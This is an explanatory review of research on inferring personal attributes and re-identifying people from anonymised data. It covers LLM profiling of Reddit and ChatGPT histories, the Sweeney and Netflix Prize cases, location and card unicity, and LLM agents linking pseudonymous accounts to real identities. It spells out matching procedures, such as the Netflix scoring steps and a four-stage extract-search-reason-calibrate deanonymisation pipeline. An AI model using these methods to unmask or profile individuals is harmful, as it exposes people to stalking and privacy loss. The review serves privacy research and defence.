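*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had better labels, because it used 208 Reddit users who had given their age or sex in the tag beside their username. Comments that stated either outright were removed, which left about 450 per person. GPT-4o read each person's whole history at once and got 92% of the ages and sexes right, counting an age range as right if it included the true age. Seven users' histories were too long for it to process. The same method got 89% right across eight attributes on SynthPAI, a collection of invented profiles and comments that researchers use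 to avoid exposing real people.

Khan and colleagues also built a system that traces each inference to particular posts. For a typical inference, it cited only about 3% of a user's posts. From those posts alone, GPT-4o could recover the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. A few posts contain much of the information, but the rest of the user's history adds to it.

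A screenshot of a delivery map, a favourite snack shop and a regular metro station may together reveal where a writer lives, even if none of them would alone. For *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues built 50 invented accounts with 1,569 images, based on patterns in 318 real accounts on Rednote and Instagram. They designed 63% of the leaked facts to require several posts, so this figure doesn't estimate how often that happens in real life.

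Their score gives more credit for exact answers and for sensitive ones:

score = Σ(gⱼ × sⱼ) / Σsⱼ

Here gⱼ is how correct and specific an answer is, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (exact), and sⱼ is how sensitive the fact is, from 1 to 5. A single AI agent scored 0.44. A system that formed hypotheses and checked them against other posts and the web scored 0.55. Without the checking step, this system gave more answers that were at least roughly right, but its score fell.

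Other tests compare models with people. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues asked 251 volunteers to provide ten photos each and report twelve of their own attributes. The system beat human judges by 15% on abstract attributes such as personality type and leadership tendency, and took 3.5 minutes per person, compared with 11.5 for the judges. The 15% lead is hard to interpret because people's own reports of their leadership tendency are a weak standard of truth. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), the best model used text and images to infer twelve attributes of invented people and averaged only 54%. That was still nearly 18 percentage points better than a group of 20 computer science students.

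### What chat histories give away

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work or education. The researchers removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model that anyone can download, to infer who had written the rest.

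The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1 and are high only when both are high.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional trained classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model got someone's gender or country right, it usually did so from the first 5% of their history, the smallest portion tested. Getting their age right typically took 70% of the history.

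The result for country is less surprising than it looks, because writing in Portuguese already points strongly to Brazil or Portugal. The filter for self-descriptions also did not cover location, and the tool for detecting names worked only on English, so some place names may have remained.

For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT conversations were the best source for age, education and voting preference, Google searches were best for income and gender, and YouTube searches were best for religion. Google searches gave an F1 of 0.90 for gender, but 174 of the 212 users were men, so always guessing "man" would have scored about 0.74.

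### Why deleting names and places does little

Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool that blanked out names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with its place names removed. Across the five attributes the tool was supposed to protect, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest.

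Such a tool would delete "Melbourne" and leave "hook turn", because it looks only for certain kinds of words. The natural remedy is to use a language model to find the clues. *Adversarial anonymisation*, as *GRASP* (2026) describes it, is a loop:

1. One model reads the text and guesses the writer's attributes.
2. Another model edits the text to remove whatever supported those guesses.
3. The first model guesses again, and the two continue until little remains to infer.

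In the Melbourne example, the first edit might change "waiting for a hook turn" to "waiting to turn". If the model still guessed Australia because of a slang word, the next edit would remove that word.

Each edit also removes some meaning. Removing the mention of a hook turn hardly matters in a complaint about traffic, but it ruins a question about how to make one. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes hiding only the clues that the writer's purpose does not require. The usual loop also relies on large remote models, so people must send their private text to a company in order to protect it. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) addresses this weakness. *GRASP* trains one small model to guess private details, rewrite the text and judge whether its meaning survived, all on the user's own computer. But the loop removes only the clues that its own model detects, and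 a stronger model may detect more.

In a recent test, a model avoided stating private facts more often than it avoided implying them. *InferPriv* (2026) examined personalised assistants, which know private facts about a user and write messages on the user's behalf. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from low to high cut outright disclosure from 18% to 5%, but a recipient with one guess per reply could still infer the private fact 35% of the time, down from 42%. Instructions to protect privacy reduced disclosure to zero, but the recipient could still infer the fact 21% to 25% of the time.

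Khan and colleagues found that deleting the few posts their system cited reduced successful inference much more than deleting the same number at random. A person could therefore start with those posts and may not need to rewrite the rest.

### Guesses that follow stereotypes

The mistakes in the ChatGPT study followed a pattern. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four assumptions behind many of its guesses: that people who write about technical topics are men, that people with technical skill are Westerners, that people who write fluent English are American, and that people with contemporary interests are young. The model misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men. It failed to place 47% of the Pakistanis in Pakistan, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the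 United States or Britain 91% of the time.

In Bayesian terms, the model used a prior from the wrong population. A fluent English speaker asking about Linux may well be more likely to be American than Pakistani if drawn from everyone who writes on the web, but not if drawn from these donors. Models have learned a lot about such base rates. When Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census facts about foreign-born New Yorkers, it guessed their place of birth, income and sex almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 census records.

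Knowledge like this improves accuracy on average, but the model makes its errors on people who are unusual for their group, such as women who write software. An unusual combination of traits makes a person easy to single out, but it also makes those traits harder to guess.

A small experiment with newer models shows the same problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's was mostly about ice hockey. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

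| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90% of the time. Even the better models relied on the list of options. Without it, Fable 5 estimated the teenager's age to within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only 26% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 33%. Five of the six models were no more likely to be right when they were more confident. Lee chose the three texts because they defy the stereotype, so the results don't measure how often models make this mistake, but they do show that some models make it confidently.

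### Posts that an AI has polished

More and more people use language models to polish their writing, which accidentally removes some of these clues. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models polish texts by people whose traits were known, then used classifiers trained on the original versions to predict those traits from the polished ones. F1 fell by about 0.06 on average. The score for age fell most, from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from random guessing. Gender fell from 0.69 to 0.62 and political party from 0.66 to 0.59, both still well above the roughly 0.49 expected from guessing. An earlier study by the same group, *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), found only a slight decline, which was seldom statistically significant.

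Polishing a text with AI also made the classifiers more likely to guess that its writer was older, male or a Democrat. People who polish their writing this way may therefore end up with a false profile rather than none.

Polishing a post with AI is weak protection for someone who wants to stay private. The classifiers were trained only on unpolished writing, so one trained on polished text might recover some of what they missed. Desai and colleagues found that models also name authors less accurately when the text is AI-generated, but a text that an AI wrote contains less of the person than one it corrected. Polishing mostly changes the style and keeps the content, so a mention of a hook turn would normally remain.

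## How few data points identify someone in an anonymised dataset?

Three or four ordinary facts are often enough to identify someone. Well before language models existed, researchers could pick one person's record out of a million nameless ones from a few films the person had rated or a few shops the person had visited. To *anonymise* a dataset, its owner usually removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers. *Re-identification* means linking one of the remaining records to the person it belongs to. A computer can do this without any insight into people, by finding the record that matches what somebody already knows about the person.

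### Postcode, sex and date of birth

In the 1990s most US states collected records of hospital stays, and many shared copies that left out patients' names but often kept their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts beside each voter's name. In 1997 she used those facts to find the medical records of Massachusetts governor William Weld.

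The list had 54,805 voters. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, nearly seven for every voter, so most voters were likely to be the only person with their combination. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and date of birth would uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

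The estimate is plausible, because ZIP code, sex and birth date together supply slightly more bits of information than it takes to pick out one American. Not everyone is unique, though, because birthdays fall at random, so some people share a combination while other combinations go unused. A reader of John D. Cook's blog calculated that about 64% of residents would be unique in a ZIP code with 25,000 people and 56,940 possible combinations of sex and birth date.

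Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used census counts for every ZIP code to estimate that ZIP code, sex and date of birth uniquely identified 61% of the US population in 1990 and 63% in 2000. The counts are broken down by sex and age but not by birthday, so he assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and birth year, each has a (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of having a birthday that nobody else in the group has. The typical American under 50 was in a group of about 200, which makes the chance 58%.

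Golle could not explain why Sweeney's figure was so much higher, but suspected the 1990 ZIP code data. Sweeney's counting rule is a more likely reason. She treated everyone in an age group in a ZIP code as identifiable if the group was no larger than the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24 there are 4,380 combinations, so she would have counted everyone in a group of 4,380 people as identifiable. With random birthdays, only about 37% of them would have a unique combination.

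Golle's figures for 2000 also show how much depends on the exact birthday:

| Known besides sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |

People over 50 are easier to single out, and students are harder because many live together. Golle advised men willing to lie on forms to claim to be 21 and from Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, because 4,099 others would match those details.

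### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers. The data included only the ratings, their dates and a number for each subscriber. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the data.

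Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed otherwise. (This is the Narayanan of the "33 Bits of Entropy" blog.) Their method starts with a few films that someone is known to have seen, roughly when they rated them, and what they thought of them. It then works as follows:

1. It compares these facts with every record in the dataset. A record earns points for each known film that it contains, and earns more the closer its rating and date are to the known ones.
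2. It gives rare films more weight, dividing the points for each film by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. It adds up the points for each record. A wrong fact earns the right record few points or none, but doesn't rule it out.
4. It compares the best score with the second best. If the gap is no more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, it reports that it has found no match.

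Rarely rated films should get more weight because they supply more information. Knowing that a subscriber rated a film that only 100 of the 480,189 subscribers had rated gives about 12 of the 19 bits needed to find one record. A film with 100,000 ratings gives about 2 bits.

The last step guards against naming the wrong person when the right one isn't in the data, which was a risk because Netflix had released the records of only about one subscriber in eight. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this step by deleting a target's record and running the method again. When enough of the target's films were known, the method usually detected that the record was missing.

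Two ratings, with dates correct to within three days, identified 68% of subscribers. For the other 32%, they left a shortlist of around eight people, so about 3 more bits of information were needed to identify the subscriber. With eight ratings, the method identified 99% of subscribers even when two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight identified 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. That condition is easy to meet, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

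The method works because people's tastes overlap little. When Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the lists of films that subscribers had rated, they found that for most subscribers, no one else's list in the dataset was even half the same. The company's alterations also made little difference. When two acquaintances gave the researchers their real rating histories, at most 1 of 306 ratings differed from the dataset for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

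These percentages come from simulations that took the "known" facts from the Netflix data itself. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the public ratings of Internet Movie Database (IMDb) users, but only a few dozen of them because the site restricts automated copying. They found matches for two of those users in the Netflix data. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly everyone else the gap was no more than 2. One of the two records contained strong opinions on political documentaries and films about Jesus that the person had not rated on IMDb. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to occur by chance.

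Language models now link accounts better than this method, mainly because they can read ordinary writing, whereas the method needs data already arranged in a table.

### Phones and bank cards

A phone company's records show which antenna a phone used and when, so they trace where its owner went. Researchers measure how distinctive these traces are by *unicity*, the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out using a given number of points chosen at random from their own records.

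de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest antenna, singled out 95% of them. Picking one of 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits, so each point needs to add only about 5. Blurring the data helps surprisingly little. Uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser reduces it by only about a fifth.

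Card payments are nearly as revealing. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) analysed three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. It gives the example of searching for Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on the 24th. If only one card in the data was used in both places on those days, it is Scott's, and its other records show where he bought shoes and how much he paid.

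Four such purchases singled out 90% of the cardholders, and knowing the approximate prices raised the chance of singling someone out by 22% on average. The team then blurred the data by grouping shops into areas of 350 and dates into 15-day periods, and by giving only rough prices. Four purchases now singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten still singled out more than 80%. Women were somewhat easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes were easier to single out than people with low ones. How people divided their shopping among shops best predicted both differences.

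The figures vary with the population. In phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people. More points never raised the share much above 80%, since people who rarely use their phones leave few records to match.

### Is it the right person?

A person who is the only match in a dataset may not be the only match in the wider population. Suppose a health insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, and an employer finds exactly one record with an employee's sex, ZIP code and date of birth. The insurer can reply that the record may belong to another customer with the same details, and that the employee may be among the 99,000 whose records it did not publish. Critics of re-identification research have argued that this doubt protects people, especially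 when the published sample is small.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how large the doubt really is. Their statistical model learns from the sample how common each trait is and how the traits go together, and uses this to estimate p, the probability that a random person has a particular combination. In a population of n people, the chance that someone with the combination is the only one is:

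chance of being unique = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

In Weld's case, the model gives an average of about 0.54 other men with the same date of birth and ZIP code, which means he had a 58% chance of being unique. Sweeney's match was more likely than that to be right, because even if one other man shared his details, she would still have had a one in two chance of picking Weld. Averaged over all the possibilities, her match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the hospital data had also included the fact that the patient had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

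The team tested the model on 210 populations, made by selecting different sets of traits from censuses and surveys. Given data on only 1% of a population, the model was wrong about one time in 15 when it estimated someone's chance of being unique at above 95%. It also estimated that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. That figure became famous, but few attackers know 15 such facts about a stranger. The result for Weld is more worrying because most of his colleagues could have said how many children he had.

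### Does a bigger crowd protect people?

Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data, argued that the high unicity figures came from small datasets. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) checked El Emam's method against real phone records. The method assumes that everyone in the data is either unique or matches exactly one other person, which always produces the lowest possible estimate. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86%. From that figure, the method predicts that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real share was about 70%.

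The team's records covered only a million people, so it extrapolated to larger datasets in two ways. A simulation based on when people use their phones, how often, and how they divide their time between places estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The other estimate relies on a mathematical proof that this share falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows. Extending the slope at one million people in a straight line therefore gives a minimum of 22% for four points and 87% for five. The true figure for four points could be well below 93%, but even the minimum is far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

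Rocher and colleagues' scaling law forecasts how an identification technique's accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. A technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Face recognition loses accuracy much more slowly. Rocher and colleagues forecast that one Google system could correctly identify 62% of people from a single photo if it had everyone on Earth to choose from. Techniques that match data on people's habits also lose accuracy slowly, as *Expanding the attack surface* found for location and grocery records.

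Recognising authors by their writing was among the techniques forecast to fail quickly as the number of candidates grew, with accuracy dropping steeply beyond 100 to 1,000. That forecast was for an older method, tested on 500 authors, and does not cover models like Fable 5.2, which can name some authors without a list of candidates.

The same work explains why the 33-bit rule predicts poorly. Two sets of traits can both supply 40 bits on average, yet one could correctly identify 99% of the world's people and the other only 45%. With the second set, some people have extremely rare combinations that raise the average, while many others share common ones.

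### Who would do it, and with what?

An attacker also needs a second source that connects the known facts to a name. Unicity studies skip this step by taking the known points from the dataset itself. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* also used a single dataset, from about 4,700 American adults who had worn activity trackers for a health survey. A model matched some days of each person's record to other days, and got about 94% right. Both sets of days came from the same nameless survey, so an outsider would need named activity data for the same people. The matching also relied heavily on demographic details, and succeeded for 32% when the model had only age and sex alongside the activity data.

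For many datasets, however, a second source isn't hard to find. Sweeney had voter lists, and the Netflix researchers had IMDb. After New York released taxi trip records with badly disguised cab numbers, researchers could follow celebrities' journeys by reading the numbers off cabs in paparazzi photos, as *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts. An employer or former partner may not need a second dataset, because they already know where someone was on four occasions.

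According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Sweeney later used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 (42%) of 579 volunteers in a public genome project who had given their ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as matches. The 42% rate is lower than both her own estimate of uniqueness and Golle's, as one would expect if the public records were incomplete.

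The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called Sweeney's work important but said it was not an indictment of de-identification. The genome volunteers had left their full birth dates and ZIP codes in the data, which careful de-identification would have removed or blurred. This argument is weaker for phone and card records, because the places and times are what make those records useful.

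Sceptics also point out that few malicious re-identifications are on record. Researchers and journalists carried out the cases that Rocher and colleagues list. In 2016, journalists identified politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million Germans and found details of the politicians' health and sexual preferences. In Australia, researchers re-identified people in published medical records within six weeks of the records' release. These cases show that outsiders can re-identify people, but give little indication of how often anyone does it to cause harm. Blackmailers would keep their methods secret, so the lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

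The danger also lasts, because nobody can withdraw a dataset once people have copied it. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that someone whose Netflix history has been linked to their name can't regain anonymity by adopting a new pseudonym. If they mention a few of the same films under it, they can be identified from the old record.

### Hiding in a group, or hiding in noise

Under *k-anonymity*, the data's owner decides which facts an outsider might know, such as age and postcode, and blurs or deletes them until at least k people share every remaining combination. With k = 5, a hospital might replace birth dates with decades and postcodes with districts until each record matches at least four others on those facts. But if all five patients in a group have the same illness, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns the diagnosis. The owner also has to guess what outsiders know,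 which is hopeless for film ratings or purchases because a colleague might remember any entry. Making five Netflix subscribers look alike across hundreds of films would mean deleting nearly everything useful in the data.

*Differential privacy* protects the results calculated from a dataset. The owner keeps the records and adds random noise to each result, so that it would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of possible results R:

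P(result from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in R)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. In terms of Bayes' rule, e^ε is the largest likelihood ratio that the result can provide about whether someone is in the data. At ε = 0.1 that is about 1.1, or 0.14 bits, however much the attacker already knows. But a smaller ε also makes the result less accurate. At this setting, a count of patients would typically be off by about 10, which hardly matters for a city but makes the count useless for a village with three cases. Each further result weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up.

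### Hospital letters without the names

Neither defence suits a doctor's letter, which has no columns to blur and is useful only if people can read it. Hospitals *pseudonymise* letters, replacing names and other identifiers with invented ones. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports a test of how well this works. Maier and his colleagues combined 13 programs for finding identifiers, including language models, and replaced anything that at least one of them flagged.

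In 400 German hospital discharge letters, the combination caught 99.98% of the words that named people, but it also flagged about 13% of the words that didn't. A program that extracts medications from the letters did almost as well after the replacements as before.

The team then tried to match documents about the same person, also using 58,636 e-mails from the energy company Enron, in which the same people appear repeatedly. With the original text, their method ranked the right person first 72% of the time. After pseudonymisation, the rate fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker first trained a model for the task. The higher figure is still almost 150 times the rate expected from guessing. For the hospital letters, the attacker with a trained model got about one right out of 138, no better than chance.

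Another attack tried to decode the invented names by comparing how often each occurred with how common real names are. It identified nobody, and the only names it got right were real ones that the detectors had missed and left in the text. When Maier's team replaced an identifier only if two programs both detected it, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the simpler linking attack became about five times as successful. He concludes that hospitals should focus on finding every name rather than on inventing cleverer replacements.

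These results are encouraging for German letters, but the detectors were less reliable in some other languages. In a mixed collection of texts, they caught 99% of the words naming people in English but only 88% in Arabic. The attacks also only tried to link documents or decode names, so they did not test whether a reader might recognise someone from the story itself. A letter about a lighthouse keeper with a rare heart defect may identify him to anyone who knows him, even with every name replaced.

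## Can a model link a pseudonymous account to a real person?

A forum account is mostly prose, which older methods of re-identifying people could not use. Its owner posts under a made-up name, often for years, and mentions details such as an employer, a town or a dog. Linking such an account to a real person used to take a skilled investigator hours of reading and searching, so it was rarely worth the effort.

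Language models can now do much of that work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took people's profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network where members use their real names, and searched for the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Their system found 54% of them among about 89,000 accounts, and nine in ten of its matches were correct. But these people had not hidden their accounts, and people who do are probably harder to find.

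### An agent with a search engine

In the simplest test, an AI agent was given a description of a person and had to identify them. An agent is a model that chooses what to search for and which results to read.

The team chose 338 Hacker News users who linked to their own LinkedIn page, so that it could check the answers against known identities. A model summarised each user's posts and removed details that would directly identify them, such as their name, web addresses, usernames and software projects. It kept universities, home towns, hobbies and colleagues' names, since searching for any one of these would not single out the user.

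The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. The team also tried it on three smaller groups:

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
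| Scientists interviewed by Anthropic | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

The career group had posted their LinkedIn addresses to get comments on their résumés. Otherwise, many of them talked about software in general and never mentioned an employer or project, so the agent had little to search for.

The scientists are the only group in the table whose identities someone had tried to hide. Anthropic had an AI interview 125 scientists about how they use AI in their research, and published the transcripts with some identifying details removed. The agent tried to identify the 33 who talked about their past research, and named 11. The team read the transcripts by hand and judged nine of the names correct, which is 7% of all 125 scientists. They found that the other two people's careers contradicted what the interviewees had said. Nobody has confirmed the nine, because Anthropic did not publish the interviewees'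 names. Tianshi Li, a privacy researcher, had earlier identified six people from the same collection.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

With a web agent, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a matching system that works without the web and whose parts they could test separately. It takes one person's profile and a fixed candidate pool, and either picks a match or abstains. It has four stages:

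1. *Extract*: a model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short summary of what it reveals about the owner.
2. *Search*: a second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, as retrieval systems do with photos. Comparing the lists is quick even for a very large pool, and produces a shortlist.
3. *Reason*: a model reads the shortlisted summaries and picks the likeliest match, or none.
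4. *Calibrate*: the system ranks its matches by how sure it is, so that the user can keep only the safest ones.

Extraction replaces the ready-made table that the older methods needed. Search makes the task practical but is not accurate enough by itself. In one of the Reddit tests, the right profile ranked first in about 60% of searches and in the top 15 in about 80%, so reading those 15 summaries closely can find many of the correct profiles that search did not rank first.

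An invented example in the paper shows what reading the comments adds to comparing scores. Someone gives a film 7 out of 10 and praises an actor's rooftop fight. Three candidates gave the film 8, 6 and 3. The first two scores are equally close to 7, but the candidate who gave it 6 also praised the actor and the rooftop scene, so the model picks that one.

Calibration matters because a close resemblance is poor evidence of identity. When the team ranked people by their similarity to their best candidate, those with a true match in the pool ranked barely higher than those without one. It worked better to ask the model how confident it was in each match, or to run a tournament in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one. A tournament needs many targets, so it would suit a government tracing thousands of accounts but not a stalker trying to trace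 just one.

### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

In the largest cross-platform test, the team took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, as someone might do to find out what an ex-partner or employee writes under another name. All 987 owners had an account in the pool, and the team again removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts.

The scores below are recall at a fixed precision. The last column shows the share of the 987 people the system correctly identifies when it keeps only its most confident matches, with the cutoff set so that 99% of those kept are right.

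| Method | At 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix Prize attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search, reason and calibrate | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% is partly due to a weak baseline, the Netflix method. To apply it, the team reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as having worked at Google or knowing a certain programming language, which discards most of what people write about themselves. Compared with a modern text search, the last two stages still raise recall at 99% precision about tenfold. With less reasoning effort, recall was 36.0%.

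The 99% column is also less stable than the others. It is based on about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, so one additional high-confidence mistake can shift the cut-off substantially. In a separate analysis of the same pool, recall at 99% precision was 33.0%, while recall at 90% precision hardly changed.

The team knew the right answers when it chose these cut-offs. Without those answers, an attacker has to judge from other cases how far to trust the system's confidence.

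### Film fans, and the same person a year later

Few people publicly link their accounts, so for larger tests the team split single Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves. In one test, a user's 2024 posts in the main film forum became one profile and their posts in five smaller film forums became the other. The profiles contained only film reviews that a model had extracted from the posts. The pool held 9,781 users.

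| Films discussed in both profiles | Users | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Two ratings were enough to identify most Netflix subscribers, but those ratings came from the same record the researchers were trying to find. Reddit users rarely give a film a score, so the model had to estimate one from their tone. A user may also describe the same film differently in another forum. Only about one user in 40 had discussed ten or more of the same films in both forums, and taste in films alone was seldom enough to link the accounts of the rest.

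The other test split each history by date and removed a year of comments from the middle, so that both halves could not discuss the same news or house move. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later starting a new one. The team looked for the later halves of 5,000 users in a pool of 10,000. At 99% precision, matching users by the forums they had posted in found 0.2% of them. Extract and search found 16.0%, reasoning raised that to 20.3%, and the tournament raised it to 38.4%. At 90% precision, the full system found 67.3%.

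These users had at least three years on the site and at least 100 comments in each half. Someone who has posted five times under a new name gives the system far less to compare.

### Larger pools

A bigger pool contains more people who happen to resemble the target. To measure the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with random subsets of the Hacker News pool. The table gives recall at 90% precision, and its last two rows are extrapolations.

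| Candidates | With reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

For the extrapolations, the team fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size. With reasoning, each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points:

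recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

A straight line can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. In the earlier example of Rocher and colleagues' scaling law, a straight line would have predicted 61% accuracy among 10,000 people, when the law gives 21%. The measurements here stay fairly close to the line from 10 to 89,000 candidates, and a pool of 1 million is only 11 times larger than the largest one tested, so the figure for 1 million is plausible. The figure for 100 million is little more than a guess, because that pool is more than 1,000 times larger than any tested.

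For the date-split Reddit accounts, a similar line fitted to results at three pool sizes gives about 35% recall among 1 million candidates. The team thinks a realistic Reddit search would involve about that many candidates, and calls its estimate coarse.

### When most people have no account to find

Everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account in the pool. Most people on LinkedIn presumably don't have one, which affects how much anyone can trust a match.

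If the system searches for 1,000 people who all have an account, 54% recall and 90% precision mean it makes 540 right matches and 60 wrong ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 have an account, it finds 54 of them. Assuming it still picks a wrong account for 6% of the people it searches for, it also makes 60 wrong matches, and its precision falls to 54 out of 114, or 47%. If only ten have an account, it finds about five, and only 8% of its matches are right.

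The general formula, with simpler symbols than the paper's, is:

precision = m × r / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × v)

Here m is the share of people who have a match, r is recall, w is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong account, and v is the share of people without a match for whom it picks any account. The example sets m to 0.1, r to 0.54, and both w and v to 0.06. The LinkedIn test cannot measure v. Its true value could be higher than 0.06, because there is no correct account to outrank the wrong ones, or lower, because a careful system may reject every candidate.

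Lermen and colleagues did measure v for the date-split Reddit accounts, by adding 5,000 people whose matching half-account was missing from the pool. When m is low, an attacker can require more confidence before accepting a match. The team reports that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find at least 9% of the people with matches at 90% precision. They tested this without the tournament, because including it would have required too many expensive reruns.

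A test with 5,000 such people is too small to support the claim for one in 10,000. In a million searches, 100 people would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision allows only one wrong match in the million. Even one mistake in 5,000 tries would be an error rate of 200 per million. The 9% must therefore come from a cut-off at which the system made no mistakes about these people, but no mistakes in 5,000 tries is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 600 per million.

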